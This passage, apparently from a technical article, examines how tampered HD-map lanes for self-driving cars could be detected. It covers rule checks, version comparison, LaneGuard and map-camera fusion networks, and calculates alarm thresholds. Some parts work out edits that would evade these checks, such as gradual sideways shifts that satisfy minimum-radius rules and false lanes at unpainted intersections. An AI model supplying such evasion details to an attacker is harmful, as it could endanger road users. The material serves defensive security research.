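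Another test checked 13 generated maps against a rule from a German road-design guideline that requires a turning radius of at least 10 meters. None broke the rule, but the test included no inserted bends that were too tight, so it doesn't show whether the rule would catch one.

The table applies the rules in these papers to edits like those discussed earlier.

| Edit | Rule that should catch it |
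|---|---|
| A lane no longer meets the next one | Ends must match |
| A boundary moves in one lane's entry but not in its neighbor's | Neighbors must share a boundary |
| 1 m sideways shift over 5 m of road | Minimum radius (the bend has a radius of 5.1 m) |
| 1 m sideways shift of all lanes over 40 m | None (324 m) |
| Lane widened from 3 m to 5 m without narrowing a neighbor | None |

The widened lane passes because all the defects tested were lanes that were too narrow, and the paper describes no upper limit on width. On an ordinary road, taking 2 meters from a 3-meter neighboring lane would leave it 1 meter wide, which a minimum-width rule should catch. But the Waseda team's lanelet was at an intersection, where lanes already cross and overlap, so widening one need not narrow another.

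An upper limit on lane width would help against the largest edits, but it could hardly exclude 3.5 meters, which is common for real lanes. At that width, the Waseda car had already moved by 0.60 meters.

For a smooth bend, the radius rule sets only a minimum length. With the half-cosine shape used earlier, a sideways shift of A meters keeps to a radius of at least R if its length is at least

L = π · √(A · R / 2)

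With R = 10 meters, a 1-meter shift needs 7 meters of road, and a shift of a full 3.5-meter lane needs just over 13 meters. The rule therefore allows curves that are too tight for the car at normal speed, since a 10-meter radius at 36 km/h requires more grip than the tires have.

Tighter rules would catch more clumsy edits, but no rule of this type can establish that a lane is where the map puts it. In the 2026 study, He and colleagues say they did not aim to align the maps precisely with the real road, yet the maps passed every rule they were tested on.

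### Comparing a new map with the old one

A map company can also compare each update with the previous version and hold back any lane that has moved. This would expose both the widened lane and the smooth bend, but it would also hold back correct updates when real lanes move.

In *Continuous Verification and Safe Localization in Semantic High Definition Maps*, a 2024 doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, Pauls compared aerial photographs of 79 kilometers of German highway taken two or five years apart. Markings or guardrails changed on about 16% of the length per year, ranging from 4% on one highway to 36% on another. City streets may change less. Pauls cites a study of 127 kilometers of urban road that found no lasting change in two years, though temporary changes affected 8.8% of the length.

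If 16% of the road changes each year, about 0.3% changes in an average week. An update that alters far more than that is suspicious, but one false lane among real changes would not stand out. Its shape would not reveal it either. Pauls notes that road builders deliberately make the transition from the old layout to the new one smooth, so a real change often starts small and grows with distance, as a gradual false one does.

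For the lanes that have moved, someone still has to find out whether the road moved as well.

### LaneGuard: using a map to check the camera

The best-measured comparison between a map and live sensing uses the map to check the camera rather than the reverse. In *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (2024), Takami Sato, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, present LaneGuard, a method for protecting lane-keeping systems from road patches that fool the camera. LaneGuard treats the map as trustworthy on the grounds that companies manage map data privately and attackers cannot easily reach it.

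LaneGuard takes the planned route from an ordinary navigation map and slides it sideways until it passes through the car. It then measures the area between the route and the lane center that the camera detects, over the next 20 meters:

δ = ∫₀²⁰ |route(x) − lane(x)| dx

Dividing δ by 20 gives the average gap, which was about 1.5 meters in normal driving and about 7 meters under attack. The team set the alarm at about 4.5 meters. It caught 89% of 80 simulated attacks and gave false alarms on 12% of 11,558 recorded stretches of normal driving.

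A 12% false-alarm rate is far too high for a system that stops the car, particularly since LaneGuard makes 20 comparisons a second. Averaging over several frames didn't help, because the errors hardly change from one frame to the next. LaneGuard raised no false alarms in a live test on 2 kilometers of highway, but at 120 km/h that distance is one minute of driving.

To check a map instead, a vehicle would run the same comparison with the camera as the reference. A large gap would show only that either the camera or the map is wrong. LaneGuard would be a poor tool for this because its sideways slide, which is necessary with a map that has one line per road, also removes any constant offset. The lane that shifts 1 meter to the side over 40 meters adds at most about 7 square meters to δ, which is a quarter of the normal value and less than a tenth of the alarm level. Beyond the transition, where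 the false lane runs parallel to the true one, the shift adds nothing.

A navigation map from a second supplier is similarly limited. It may reveal a false road or a false turn, but not a lane that is 1 meter off, because navigation maps are often misaligned with lane maps and one road line can stand for several lanes. In *Online Navigation Refinement*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to label 2.6 million lane pieces by hand to train a network that matches live lanes to roads.

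### Checking signs and traffic lights one by one

With an HD map and better sensors, a vehicle can check individual map entries. Pauls built such a system with cameras and lidar. It treats a traffic light detected where the map has one as evidence that the entry is still correct, and laser beams passing through that spot as evidence of a change. If a truck blocks the view, the entry's status stays unknown. Simpler systems report only changes, so a map looks correct whenever something hides the changed part.

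The system confirmed many signs and traffic lights from more than 50 meters away. In over 1,000 simulated changes, it never confirmed an entry that had changed. By the usual statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, assuming real changes resemble the simulated ones.

With a map three years out of date, the software still located the car to within 3 centimeters on average, but it produced a position only 61% of the time, compared with about 80% on a current map. It gave no position where the landmarks were ambiguous. Because the position comes from landmarks such as signs and lights, moving a lane boundary in the map would not affect it. The vehicle could therefore use this reliable position to compare the mapped lane with the painted one.

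Pauls did not test that comparison, because the system checked signs and lights rather than lanes. The thesis sketches how confirmed signs could support the entries that depend on them, such as traffic rules. But it also notes that unmarked lane boundaries inside intersections correspond to no physical object, so sensors cannot confirm them.

### Networks that combine a map with live sensing

A neural network can use an existing map as a hint while drawing its own from the cameras, rather than simply accepting or rejecting the existing one. In *Mind the map!*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave their network, MapEX, deliberately imperfect maps. With cameras alone, the network scored 61.4 in average precision, the 0-to-100 measure used for MapTR above.

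| Map supplied | Map alone | Map and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Road boundaries only | 54.7 | 76.2 |
| Each line shifted at random, typically by about 1 m | 69.5 | 84.8 |
| Each point shifted at random, typically by about 5 m | 43.5 | 70.9 |
| Outdated: half the dividers and crossings gone, false crossings added, slight warping | 73.3 | 85.9 |

Even an inaccurate map helped, and the cameras corrected much of its error. This is the strongest evidence that live sensing can repair a map whose lanes are a meter out of place.

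However, the network was trained and tested on the same kinds of error, all of them random. It learned which parts of a map to rely on. When the supplied road boundaries were always exact, it reproduced them with a score of 99.9. Because it had seen no inexact boundaries in that training, it would probably have reproduced a false one just as closely, although Sun and colleagues did not test this.

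Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a wrong map in *NavMapFusion*. Their network combines camera images with road lines from OpenStreetMap. It covers a larger area, so its scores are lower. It scored 22.4 without a map and 26.6 with the correct one. The team then supplied a map of the wrong place, and also retrained the network with wrong maps in 10% of the examples.

| Wrong map | Ordinary training: right map / wrong map | Retrained: right map / wrong map |
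|---|---|---|
| Random spot, possibly far from any road | 26.6 / 20.1 | 25.9 / 24.4 |
| Another place where the car had driven | 26.6 / 17.8 | 24.7 / 24.0 |

With ordinary training, the network performed worse with a wrong map than with no map. The plausible wrong map reduced performance more than the random one, and retraining the network to resist it also lost more of the correct map's benefit, almost half. Someone who tampers with a map would aim for a plausible one, so the second row is more relevant, though a map of an entirely different place is a much cruder error than one false lane.

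Monninger and colleagues also show a night scene in which the network left out a side road that was missing from the map, and they take this as a sign that the network relies too much on the map. The example is weak evidence, because the version without a map missed the same road.

### Would live perception correct a tampered map?

It is reasonable to think that a car's sensors can detect an altered map. Cameras and lidar show the lane the car is driving in, and MapEX corrected random shifts of about a meter. Even Sato and colleagues at Waseda accept that sensors may compensate for some tampering.

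But this argument holds only if the vehicle checks the map's lane lines against what its sensors detect, and some vehicles don't. According to Sato and colleagues in Irvine, both Apollo and Autoware take their lane lines from the map without detecting them on the road. In such a system, the cameras can make the car brake for an obstacle but don't affect where it places the lane.

For vehicles that do compare the map with the lane markings they detect, the Waseda team argues that the check can fail where snow, worn paint or gaps at intersections leave markings hidden or missing, but the team has not tested this. The argument is strong for intersections, since the attacker can choose the location and the gaps are there every day. Weather is harder to plan for, but a false lane can stay in the map for weeks, and it may snow in that time.

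Relying more on the sensors is also risky. Researchers have steered lane-keeping cars off course with dirty-looking patches, small stickers, and lane lines projected from a drone, and these attacks motivated LaneGuard. Similar interference can falsify a map drawn from camera images, and the defenses tested so far work only in part.

Simple averaging shows the trade-off. Suppose a vehicle gives its sensors a weight w between 0 and 1 and its map the rest. If the map is wrong by a and the sensors by b, the lane it follows is wrong by

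(1 − w) · a + w · b

With w = 0.5, a 1-meter error in either the map or the sensor data moves the car by half a meter. To push the Waseda car over the lane line, 0.55 meters away, an attacker needs to shift the map by 1.1 meters instead of 0.55. However, an attacker can now also move the car with a false lane marking.

A vehicle can compare the lane in its map with the lane its sensors detect, and slow down when the two differ too much. An error in one source alone then can't steer the vehicle far off course. But a large enough error in either could still make it stop, so an attacker can still halt traffic. On most roads, the risk of being stopped seems preferable to the risk of being steered off course, though this depends on how large a difference makes the vehicle slow down.

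### How large a deviation should raise an alarm?

Suppose the mapped boundary is normally off by 0.2 meters, and the vehicle's measurement of the real one, including its position error, by another 0.2. These are standard deviations. If the errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of

√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 m

Suppose also that the vehicle makes one independent comparison per second and that the errors follow a bell curve.

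| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Map error caught in 95% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 m | 164 per hour | 1.03 m |
| 0.85 m | 10 per hour | 1.31 m |
| 1.13 m | One in 4 hours | 1.60 m |
| 1.41 m | One in 480 hours | 1.88 m |

The right threshold depends on what the alarm does. If it only sends a report to the map company, 0.85 meters is tolerable, because the company can wait until many cars report the same place. If it slows the car, 1.13 meters might be acceptable, with one needless slowdown every four hours. If it stops the car, even 1.41 meters looks low, because a fleet of 1,000 cars would together make about two needless stops every hour they drive.

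All of these thresholds are larger than the 0.55 meters between the Waseda car and the edge of its lane. Averaging more measurements can shrink the sensor error but not the normal map error, which is the same every time at a given spot. Four times the 0.2-meter map error is 0.8 meters, which is still more than 0.55.

Comparing boundaries rather than centerlines helps, because moving one boundary shifts the centerline by only half as much. Assuming the Waseda team moved only one side, the boundary in their four maps was off by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 meters. The 0.5-meter edit is below every threshold in the table, the 1.0-meter edit exceeds the two lowest, and the two larger edits exceed them all.

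Large errors are also more common in practice than a bell curve predicts. A bell curve based on LaneGuard's normal gap would put about 1% of comparisons above the alarm level, but the tests found 12%. This comparison is rough because the normal gap comes from a smaller set of drives. A working system would therefore need higher thresholds or a way to recognize the situations that cause most of the false alarms. No threshold helps on the unpainted part of an intersection, because the camera has no boundary to measure there.
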